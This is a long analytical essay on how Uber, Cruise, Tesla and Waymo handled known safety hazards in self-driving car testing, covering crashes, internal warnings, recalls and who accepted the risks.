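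Two accounts connect the way the car braked to a demonstration. A Business Insider investigation, summarised in Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault*, found that managers pressed engineers to "tune" the car for a smoother ride before a big year-end demonstration, which meant not letting it respond to everything it detected. A commentator's blog post, *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, describes an order, which it links to Khosrowshahi's visit, that the car should do no more than one stupid thing per ride, such as braking for something that wasn't there. The two accounts may concern different demonstrations. Both rely on insiders who spoke to reporters after a death, and the NTSB's analysis of Uber's safety culture does not mention a demonstration.

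### One operator and no safety department

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other sat beside the driver with a laptop, followed the car's path and made notes on anything unusual. In September and October, Uber combined the two jobs. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person to do both, and that the change let it put more cars on the road.

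Press reports describe the motive more directly. The unit was trying to start a ride service "as quickly as possible", according to Matousek. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change allowed a pair of operators to log twice as many miles. This is the best-documented link between a milestone and a lost safeguard in this case, because Uber itself gave federal investigators part of the explanation.

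Some employees warned managers that a person alone in the car would find it harder to stay alert for long periods, Matousek writes, and Business Insider reports that a test operator emailed concerns to Eric Meyhofer, who ran the unit. Uber told the press that it had moved to one operator slowly and that the second employee had been there to collect feedback, not to keep the car safe. The NTSB did not accept that this settled the matter, because a second person could notice a hazard and remind the driver to watch the road, whatever their job title. The remaining operator now also had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet.

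If the press reports are accurate, managers overrode a warning that a single operator might stop paying attention, and they went ahead without replacing the second operator's monitoring. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the unit identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on using phones, although it usually checked the video only after someone had reported a problem. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

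The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager who worked only on the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, handled those risks in addition to his other duties, so he had to both keep the cars running and judge whether they were safe to run.

### Why the car did not brake

The Volvo came from the factory with a system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes automatically, including for pedestrians. Uber's software switched this system off whenever the car drove itself. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems could not run together because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Both were real technical problems, and Uber solved them after the crash.

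Uber's own software handled emergencies differently. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second before acting, without alerting the operator. During that second, it checked that the hazard was real and the operator had a chance to take over. If it could then still avoid the collision within its braking limits, it braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because the designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

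The software also expected pedestrians to cross at crosswalks. It could predict that someone would cross elsewhere only if it classified that person as a pedestrian and tracked their movement, and it discarded the history of an object's movement each time it changed its mind about what the object was. The car's data show the result:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
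| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and can no longer steer around her; the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
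| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the limits on braking mattered more than the one-second delay. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 mph. Police found that the car could slow at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force at once. The software's limit was 0.71 g, and at that rate the car would have hit her at about 18 mph. The software also limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, which passengers feel as a lurch. If the car had started braking immediately but stayed within both limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph.

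These limits fit the reports about a smoother ride, since gentle braking is more comfortable, but they don't prove them. Avoiding false alarms can also improve safety, because a car that brakes hard for no visible reason is more likely to be hit from behind. Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable, but objected that Uber had removed several safeguards at once and left an operator, now working alone, to make up for all of them.

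Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a stake in that result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

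### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller sent an 890-word email to Meyhofer, software vice-president Jon Thomason, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information, a technology news site, obtained the email and published it that December.

Reports disagree about Miller's job. Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, calls him the head of Uber's self-driving truck operations. The Information, which had the email and spoke to people at the company, describes him as a manager in the testing-operations group, as does a Fortune article published two days before Sherman's. The second description is better. Both could be partly right if he managed tests on trucks, but he was one of several managers, not the head of a division.

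Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and usually blamed the operator or the technology. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports his claims that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February", that several operators did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained, and that repeated infractions rarely led to dismissal. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) reports that he also complained that operators often failed to pay attention. He thought the company "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles".

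He was just as worried about how the unit responded to incidents. In Pittsburgh a car had swerved off the road and kept driving along the sidewalk, and he wrote that colleagues "essentially ignored" this for days until he raised it with other managers. An investigation of a near-collision in late 2017 had taken two weeks. Miller had previously worked at Google's self-driving project, and Gizmodo quotes his view that Waymo might have grounded its whole fleet for weeks if one of its cars had driven on a sidewalk.

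He proposed shrinking the fleet, putting more than one operator in each car, and letting junior employees stop testing if they saw a safety problem, according to The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*. He argued that Uber could cut the fleet by as much as 85% without slowing development, because the cars already collected more data than it needed. His proposal conflicted with the programme's aim of driving more miles.

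Miller's figure for February is hard to reconcile with Uber's records. Damage nearly every other day would mean 13 or 14 cases that month, but the records show 37 incidents in about 18 months, or about two a month. In 33 of those 37, another vehicle had hit the test car, which does not fit his claim about who was usually to blame. However, the NTSB gives only incidents in self-driving mode, while Miller may have included damage that operators did when driving manually. The 37 incidents also exclude the car on the sidewalk, so the list evidently left out some near misses. Miller's own two numbers are at least compatible, since a fleet that drives 70,000 miles a week and hits something every 15,000 miles will have around 19 collisions a month. The email is good evidence of what executives heard five days before the crash, but not of how often the cars crashed.

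*Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash* (Linder, 2018) gives Uber's account that a manager wrote back to Miller, saying the company would look into his claims and had a plan to review them. No report describes a reply from Meyhofer or Thomason, or any change to the testing that week. Miller left the company three days after sending the email, and the reports do not establish why. Uber later said it had included his concerns in the safety review it held after the crash.

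The executives may have been optimistic when they received the email. ABC15 reports that a summit of Uber's leaders ended days before the crash with the participants "energized" and convinced that the company had to press on with self-driving cars. Whether they overrode Miller's warning depends on what they decided after reading it. They let the cars keep running, but someone had promised to investigate, and companies often keep operating while they look into a complaint. The decision to use one operator is a clearer override, because managers had months to reconsider it.

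### The NTSB's verdict and the operator's responsibility

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the failure of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to monitor the road and the system because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: poor procedures for assessing risk, ineffective supervision of operators, and no adequate way to counter automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

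The evidence against Vasquez is strong. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although company policy forbade her to use it. The NTSB calculated that while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed she had not touched it. Uber had trained her to watch for jaywalkers, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The rest of the system was experimental, and her job existed because it would sometimes fail, which also supports the view that she was the main cause.

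That last point also counts against Uber, because the whole design depended on the operator's attention. The NTSB cites research showing that people miss more failures as automation becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The unit had caught 18 other operators using phones, with very little checking. If Uber had replaced Vasquez with a more conscientious person, Herzberg would probably have lived, but the company would still have been running 40 cars in Tempe with one person in each and almost nobody watching the videos.

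Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice-chairman, wrote in an added statement that Uber, as well as Vasquez, had been complacent. He said the company had dropped the second operator partly because everything was going so well. This is close to normalisation of deviance, but it is hard to reconcile with the leaked documents, which show that the cars had trouble reaching 13 miles between interventions. Managers may have been confident that the arrangement was safe while also worrying that the car was not good enough to impress anyone.

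Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, but none of Uber's managers. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Three years later she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The lack of charges against managers doesn't show that their decisions were harmless. Prosecutors must show that a person's conduct meets the definition of an offence, and it is much easier to prove that somebody watched television at the wheel than to trace a death to a staffing decision five months earlier. The NTSB's finding on probable cause isn't a judgment about guilt either, since the board does not assign fault or blame.

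The board made six recommendations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate each assessment. Submission was voluntary, and only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. The board asked Arizona to make developers apply for permission with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same. It also asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, the formal set of duties and procedures that the unit had lacked. The NTSB (2019) requested responses within 90 days, but its recommendations were not binding.

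### Could the email have prevented the crash?

Miller sent his email on a Tuesday and Herzberg died that Sunday evening, so the executives had three full working days in between. Whether that was long enough to act on the email depends on what counts as acting on it.

Grounding the fleet would certainly have prevented this crash, and Uber could have done it in time, since it stopped all testing on public roads the day after Herzberg's death. Uber could also have put a second person back in each car. It had more than six operators per car in Tempe, many of them used to working in pairs, and it could have run fewer cars until it had enough people on each shift. A second person would probably have saved Herzberg, because Vasquez would have found it much harder to watch a television show beside a colleague. But that colleague might not have been watching the road, since the second person's old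 job involved looking at a laptop.

A smaller fleet would have helped only by chance. If Uber had cut its fleet by 85% and chosen the remaining cars and shifts at random, this car would have had an 85% chance of being off the road that night. Giving junior staff the right to stop testing would have made no difference unless one of them had used it that week.

Other measures would have taken too long. Uber needed months to make Volvo's braking work alongside its own system. Reviewing videos might have exposed Vasquez's phone use, but she did not work from 14 to 16 March, so reviewers would have had to check older recordings or the Saturday shift. Nobody knows whether she had used her phone on earlier trips. An ordinary investigation of Miller's claims would almost certainly not have finished by Sunday, since the unit had recently taken two weeks to look into a single near-collision.

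The email could therefore have prevented the crash only if the executives had limited or stopped the testing first and investigated afterwards. The need to do so was less obvious then than it is in hindsight, because Miller did not predict that a car would fail to recognise someone crossing in the middle of a block, and executives at a large company receive many alarming emails. But he was a manager with relevant experience, he described a car driving on a sidewalk, and he warned that operators were not paying attention, which was the weakness that mattered most on the night of the crash. Uber would have lost some test miles and perhaps some preparation for the April ride by pausing for a week or two, but the pause would have been reasonable even if Miller's figures had turned out to be exaggerated.

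The stronger counterfactual is that managers listened to the objections in the autumn of 2017. They would have had five months to act instead of five days, and would only have had to keep an arrangement that already existed.

### What Uber changed, and whether it worked

Uber returned to public roads on 20 December 2018, after an internal and an external review. It tested on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in every car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. According to the NTSB, Uber also kept Volvo's automatic braking on, removed the one-second delay, and had the software brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The software could now predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept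 an object's history when it reclassified the object.

The unit set up a safety department separate from the teams that developed and tested the cars and hired people with long experience to run it. Any employee could now report a concern and request a halt to testing. Uber had adopted some form of all three of Miller's remedies. However, a right to request a halt is weaker than stop authority, which is the power to halt a test without first getting management's agreement.

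Uber simulated the crash using its September 2018 software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her. This shows that the engineers had fixed that failure, but because they knew which crash the software had to handle, it is much weaker evidence that the software would handle other unusual situations. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the delay. That is encouraging, but a car rarely needs to brake as hard at 25 mph as at 45, and the loop was too short and slow for a clean record there to prove much about city driving. The NTSB concluded only that the changes "begin" to address the deficiencies.

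Evidence about the culture is mixed. Khosrowshahi told employees at a company meeting that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. A leaked staff survey later found that employees felt good about the safety of the cars but were stressed. The ten current and former employees who spoke to Business Insider described a paranoid workplace where people thought promotions were political, and some insiders doubted that the company had dealt with the problems that had allowed dangerous practices. The survey and these accounts can both be right, because two operators and working brakes can make a car safer even if the people who build it distrust their managers.

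In 2020 another manager in the unit sent a 1,500-word email directly to Khosrowshahi, according to a report by The Information quoted on Slashdot. The manager complained that the car struggled with simple routes and that the unit had made so little progress that "something has to be said before a disaster befalls us". The quoted passages are mainly about poor performance, so the manager may have meant a commercial disaster. But they suggest that at least one manager still felt the need to bypass the unit's leadership to be heard. That December Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, a rival developer. Uber had expected to finish the safety management system by 2024.

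## Who may accept a known hazard: Cruise, Tesla and Waymo

No developer can fix every fault before its cars drive on public roads, so somebody has to decide which faults to accept. At Uber, the manager who judged the risks of road testing was also responsible for keeping the cars running. Robotaxi companies, which carry passengers in driverless cars, face the same decision whenever an engineer finds a new fault in a fleet already in service.

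Risk acceptance, the recorded decision to operate with a known hazard, is useful only if the record states who signed it, on what evidence, for how long, and what would reverse the decision. Under the US Defense Department's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, a programme manager may accept a medium risk, but a high risk goes to a senior acquisition executive, and a representative of the people who will use the equipment must formally agree first. The evidence should concern the particular fault, because a good overall record may hide it. An expiry date forces somebody to review the decision, which NASA's six consecutive launch waivers for the shuttle's seals did not do. Setting a reversal condition in advance, such as "any injury, or two more events of this kind", keeps people from having to argue about it under a deadline.

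Suppose engineers report that a robotaxi sometimes misjudges cyclists at night. A director accepts the risk by writing that the cars may keep running for three weeks, at no more than 25 mph after dark, until new software arrives. If the director never answers the report, the company has ignored the hazard. The director may also have studied the same data and honestly disagree about the size of the hazard, expecting one crash in 50 years when the engineers expect one a year. The record should then contain both estimates, though the disagreement is hard to call honest if the director refuses to pay for a test that could settle it.

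### Cruise's estimates for children and holes

In November 2023 Sam Biddle of The Intercept, a news site, described internal safety documents and chat logs from Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. Cruise's staff had written that its cars "may not exercise additional care around children" and that the software had no precise way of recognising small children. In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy and still struck it with a side mirror at 28 mph. The cars also had trouble detecting large holes. Cruise had estimated that, with its fleet at the time, a car would drive into an empty pit about once a year and into a pit with people in it about once every four years.

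Cruise denied that its cars had failed to detect children or take appropriate care around them. It said its cars had briefly lost track of children at the roadside in simulations that summer, but that it had fixed the problem and had never encountered it on public streets. It also said its cars now avoided construction sites with digging, and that its driverless service had always outperformed a human benchmark.

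The estimates show that Cruise had measured the hazard from the holes. One occupied pit every four years is the kind of figure someone would need to decide whether to accept the risk. But the published extracts do not establish who, if anyone, looked at that figure and decided that the cars could keep running, or for how long.

An expiry date would have been especially useful at Cruise because the company was growing, and an estimate of crashes per year holds for only one fleet size. A fleet expected to drive into an occupied pit once every four years would do so about every five months if it had ten times as many cars driving in the same way. General Motors had told investors that Cruise could reach $1 billion in annual revenue by 2025 and $50 billion by 2030. In August 2023 California let the company charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Days later, after a Cruise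 car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked it to halve its fleet there. No public evidence shows that the revenue targets led anyone at Cruise to accept a particular fault, but the targets meant that any fault the company accepted would soon affect many more streets.

### The crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car had tracked her accurately until then, according to a summary that Cruise published in January 2024. But its software classified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull over after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. It dragged her underneath for about 20 feet. A mapping error contributed by keeping the car from recognising that it was already in the outermost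 lane.

Neither leaked hazard contributed to this crash, so it is not evidence that Cruise had been wrong about them. It does show how the company handled bad news. The next day Cruise's staff met officials from the mayor's office, the DMV and the federal regulator NHTSA. More than 100 employees had already been told of the dragging, including senior leaders and some of the people who gave the briefings. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about it.

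These findings come from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It concluded that leaders were fixated on correcting reports that Cruise's car, rather than the other driver, had caused the accident. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) adds that some employees who knew about the dragging did not tell the colleagues who had to explain the accident. Those colleagues learned of it while watching the video with officials. Several people represented Cruise at the meetings, so some could have known about the dragging while others did not.

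Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise paid for the review (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*), although the firm severely criticized Cruise's leaders. But in November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Its written account of the crash had left out the dragging.

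Cruise had asked the law firm to examine the events of 2 October and the company's dealings with regulators and the media afterwards. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed why the car behaved as it did. Neither review covered who had approved driving with the faults described in the leaked documents, what evidence they had used, or whether the plans for expansion had influenced them. Fortune (2024) also reports that investigators could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw on the night of 2 October.

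The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company then stopped all its driving. Its chief executive resigned, and nine other people left in December, including leaders from the legal and safety teams. Cruise also created the post of chief safety officer. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

### Javier Medrano's lawsuit against Tesla

Tesla develops Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that drives a car while its owner supervises, and has used a version of it in robotaxis since June 2025. Javier Medrano managed the test operators who drove in Houston to collect data before the service launched there in April 2026. In July 2026 news outlets reported that he was suing Tesla in federal court for dismissing him after he complained about safety. No court has tested his account, and Tesla did not respond to a request for comment, according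 to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*.

Medrano says he had to audit driving video, ride along with operators every week and handle incidents, while being on call for much of the week. He alleges that his team grew from 15 operators to 38, working around the clock in three shifts. According to Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*, he claims the company's Autopilot director had set a baseline of one manager for every 15 operators. An even split would put about 13 operators on each shift, within that baseline, but Medrano says he was the only manager for all three shifts, whereas other cities had several team leaders.

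He says he raised the staffing problem in February 2025 and received an ultimatum about his performance. When he told the director that he might end up "not sleeping or eating correctly", the director allegedly replied, "I don't get the impression you're drowning." CleanTechnica's *Fired Tesla Robotaxi Supervisor Files Suit In Houston* (2026) quotes an email in which he wrote, "This is officially my S.O.S signal," and asked for another team leader and a week or two off.

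At 2:05 a.m. on 30 March, one of the test cars was in a collision and its operator phoned Medrano. He says he handled the call "while physically asleep" and gave her unsafe guidance. She stayed at the scene for an hour, and a stranger who seemed impaired approached her. Kenney (2026), in *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'*, writes that another vehicle sideswiped the test car, while Electrek writes that the test car hit a member of the public. If Kenney's account is correct, the software may have made no error.

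The next day Medrano told the human resources department that he did not remember the call. According to The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston*, he alleges that a representative advised him to set his phone to "Do Not Disturb" if he did not want calls during test shifts. He then wrote to the department that the understaffing was a hazard on public roads. Tesla dismissed him on 1 May, days before he was due to receive a stock award, and the director blamed him for failing to delegate. Electrek reports that Tesla then promoted one of his subordinates and brought in two team leaders from Dallas.

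Medrano has an obvious interest in the outcome, since he wants his job back, lost pay and damages, and he filed the complaint without a lawyer. CleanTechnica's writer doubts his credibility, asking who would admit in court to answering calls while asleep. But the admission could make him more credible, because it gives Tesla an ordinary reason for dismissing him and he had little to gain by inventing it. Other details are less convincing, such as the working hours. According to Electrek's summary, test drivers averaged 60 to 80 hours a week, but eight-hour shifts seven days a week add up to only 56.

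Tesla's records could settle much of this, including dated emails and rosters showing how many people Medrano supervised. The most important document would be the one that set the 15-to-1 ratio. If the ratio was a safety limit and the director knew that Houston had exceeded it, Tesla was operating outside its own standard, and someone should have signed off on the exception. If it was only a planning figure, the two men may have disagreed in good faith about how many operators one manager can handle. Replacing Medrano with three people suggests that Tesla came to think one was too few, although it may have been preparing for the launch. A dismissal soon after a complaint does not prove retaliation, and the federal law that protects vehicle-industry employees who report defects may not cover a complaint about staffing.

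### What Tesla's data labellers saw

Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla data labellers and a former self-driving engineer. Labellers mark up video from Tesla's cars to train the software, and they report serious problems to engineers. Some labellers described clips of cars failing to stop for school buses, and of drivers taking over at the last second because FSD had not recognised a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Two described cars nearly hitting children.

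The reporters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to their detailed questions. Labellers see only the clips managers assign them, which probably include far more failures than ordinary driving does. Their accounts are good evidence that certain failures occurred, but not of how often they occurred. Five labellers said that people higher up treated speeding as a low priority, and one described seeing a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. A company can reasonably fix some faults before others, but leaving speeding for later means accepting the risk until it is fixed. It is not clear from the interviews whether anyone at Tesla formally accepted that risk.

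Tesla staff, like Uber's, put a lot of work into public displays. Before the company unveiled a robotaxi at a film studio in October 2024, they tested prototypes there every night for weeks, and labellers spent hundreds of hours marking kerbs and lane lines on video of the route. The labelling staff in Utah doubled to about 300 in the six months before the Austin launch and worked mainly on making the launch go smoothly. Preparing thoroughly for a small area and staying inside it is sound practice, and Waymo does it too. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was telling investors that the software did not need such local preparation, so anyone who believed him would have expected the cars to cope equally well elsewhere.

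Reuters also examined the evidence behind Tesla's claim that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers. For its own cars, Tesla had counted only crashes in which an airbag inflated, but it compared them with all crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are milder. A former NHTSA statistician compared only airbag crashes and found that Teslas using the company's driver-assistance systems went about three times as far between crashes as other cars.

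Even that figure makes FSD look safer than it is. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of every make have better safety equipment. Drivers use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and can switch it off when the road gets difficult. Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on at some point in the five seconds before it, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. Most importantly, a person was supervising the software, so the figures cannot show how safely it would drive alone. An executive who relied on them to accept a fault in a driverless car would have almost no relevant evidence. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published his letter to NHTSA's administrator, in which he called the statistics misleading and incomplete.

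### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped for buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing to NHTSA, traces this to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The new software could wrongly treat a car stopped for a bus as blocking the bus, and move the car out of the way.

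Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September through its own monitoring. Its engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to release a software fix ahead of schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Its Safety Board then considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and on 2 December decided on a recall. By then the recall was mostly a formality, because every car already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

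The Austin school district had meanwhile counted 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped school buses. In one, according to a letter described in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the car went by moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district said Waymo had refused to stop operating near schools, and CBT News reports that the company did not explain why.

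The absence of collisions is only slightly reassuring because, by the rule of three, 19 passes without one are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 15% per pass. Waymo's better argument was that the car's sensors and its ability to avoid people still worked while it was passing a bus. That makes a collision much less likely than if the car could not detect the child. But a child may run in front of the car, and the law requires drivers to stop so that the child's safety does not depend on the driver's reactions.

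In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public and that opening a query is not a finding against the company. It also notes that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

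The update could have helped a lot without being adequate, even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and around 35 school weeks then passed before the query opened. If the update had cut the weekly number of incidents by 70%, those 35 weeks would still have produced as many incidents as ten or eleven weeks at the old rate, which is more than half of the total. Some later incidents may also have had another cause. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a car in Austin that stopped behind a bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out.

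Waymo has been more cautious with other faults. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns an empty car that detected deep water on a 40 mph road and slowed but kept driving. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove into freeway construction zones.

| Fault | First event listed | Limits on where cars drove | Decision to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | None listed | 2 December 2025 |
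| Entering flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | From the same day | 24 April 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | After a review that began on 20 April, and again after 19 May | 8 June 2026 |

When Waymo filed that recall, it had no final software fix for flooded roads, so it kept its cars away from places and weather where they might meet deep water. For the construction zones, it first restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area nevertheless drove between cones into active construction lanes. The Field Safety Committee then restricted freeway driving until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes, and the cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. These decisions include a responsible body, a date, a limit on exposure and a condition for lifting it, which are most of what a risk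 acceptance needs.

Waymo could have taken a comparable measure for school buses by keeping its cars away from schools, or from bus routes, when buses were running. Not doing so would have been reasonable for a few days in November, while a tested correction was going out to the cars. The case for the restriction became much stronger when cars kept passing buses after the update, because Waymo then had a known hazard and no proven fix. The school district, which was responsible for some of the children most exposed, had also objected. Waymo may have written down good reasons for continuing, but it has not published them.

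Waymo's Safety Board compared robotaxis with human drivers. If people pass buses just as often, that is a reason not to single out robotaxis for a ban. It is still a poor reason to accept the fault, because a company can change the behaviour of its entire fleet within two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers.

### Injured test operators

The people who test the cars also bear some of the risk. TechCrunch, a technology news site, obtained injury records that employers had filed with the federal workplace safety agency. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports from these records that sudden braking and swerving injured test operators at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, at least 24 times in 2024 and 2025. Most of the injuries described are sprains and whiplash, but some operators missed months of work. In one car, the steering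 wheel spun, caught an operator's hand and bent it until he heard a crack.

*Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports that 11 of the injuries in 2025 were to staff of Transdev, a contractor that employs operators for Waymo. Waymo replied that safety was its priority and pointed to tens of millions of miles driven with operators. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few for the distance driven. Both points are fair. One operator missed 175 days of work after a Waymo car rightly braked hard for children in its path. But at least two other Waymo cases had no clear cause, and Zoox operators told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, sometimes for objects that did not exist.

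Uber's engineers had faced the same trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards, and had made their car slower to brake. A car that brakes readily is safer for pedestrians but riskier for the person inside. A developer may decide to accept this risk while it improves the software, but it should then record the decision, tell the operators about the risk and track their injuries as closely as it tracks crashes. Otherwise the hazard may appear only in a contractor's injury log, which the engineers who could reduce the hazard may never read.

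### When delay costs lives

The best argument for tolerating faults is that human drivers are dangerous too. Cruise cited more than 40,000 deaths a year on American roads in its January 2024 statement. If robotaxis crash less than people, each trip they don't make is left to a more dangerous human driver. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They used a model to compare introducing driverless cars when they are only 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In most of their scenarios waiting led to more deaths, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands over several decades.

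Waymo has the best evidence that its cars meet this condition. In 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, it reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The company collects the data itself, but it compares its cars with human drivers under similar conditions and publishes its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Even with no deaths, Waymo would need more than twice as many miles to show with 95% confidence that its cars match the human rate.

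The same argument counts against a system that crashes more often than people do. The Next Web puts the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin at four times that of human drivers. That figure is rough because the fleet there had only about 50 cars, according to a presentation by city officials that Reuters cites. But if the figure is close to right, a delay would prevent injuries. Uber couldn't have relied on the argument in 2018 either, because its test cars still needed a human to take over every few miles.

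The argument may not hold for one fault, even where it holds for a whole fleet. Suppose human drivers have a serious crash every 5 million miles and robotaxis have one every 50 million. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week then has 0.1 serious crashes a week, compared with one for human drivers over the same distance. Grounding the fleet would add 0.9 serious crashes a week if all the passengers switched to cars with human drivers, so a company should not do it without good reason.

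Now suppose the fault matters only near school buses, and the company could avoid them by giving up 2% of its driving. That restriction would add 2% of 0.9, or 0.018, serious crashes a week, about one a year. If the fault would cause more than one serious crash a year, the restriction prevents more harm than it causes, even though the fleet as a whole is ten times safer than human drivers. The threshold is lower if some passengers would take a bus or stay at home instead of going by car.

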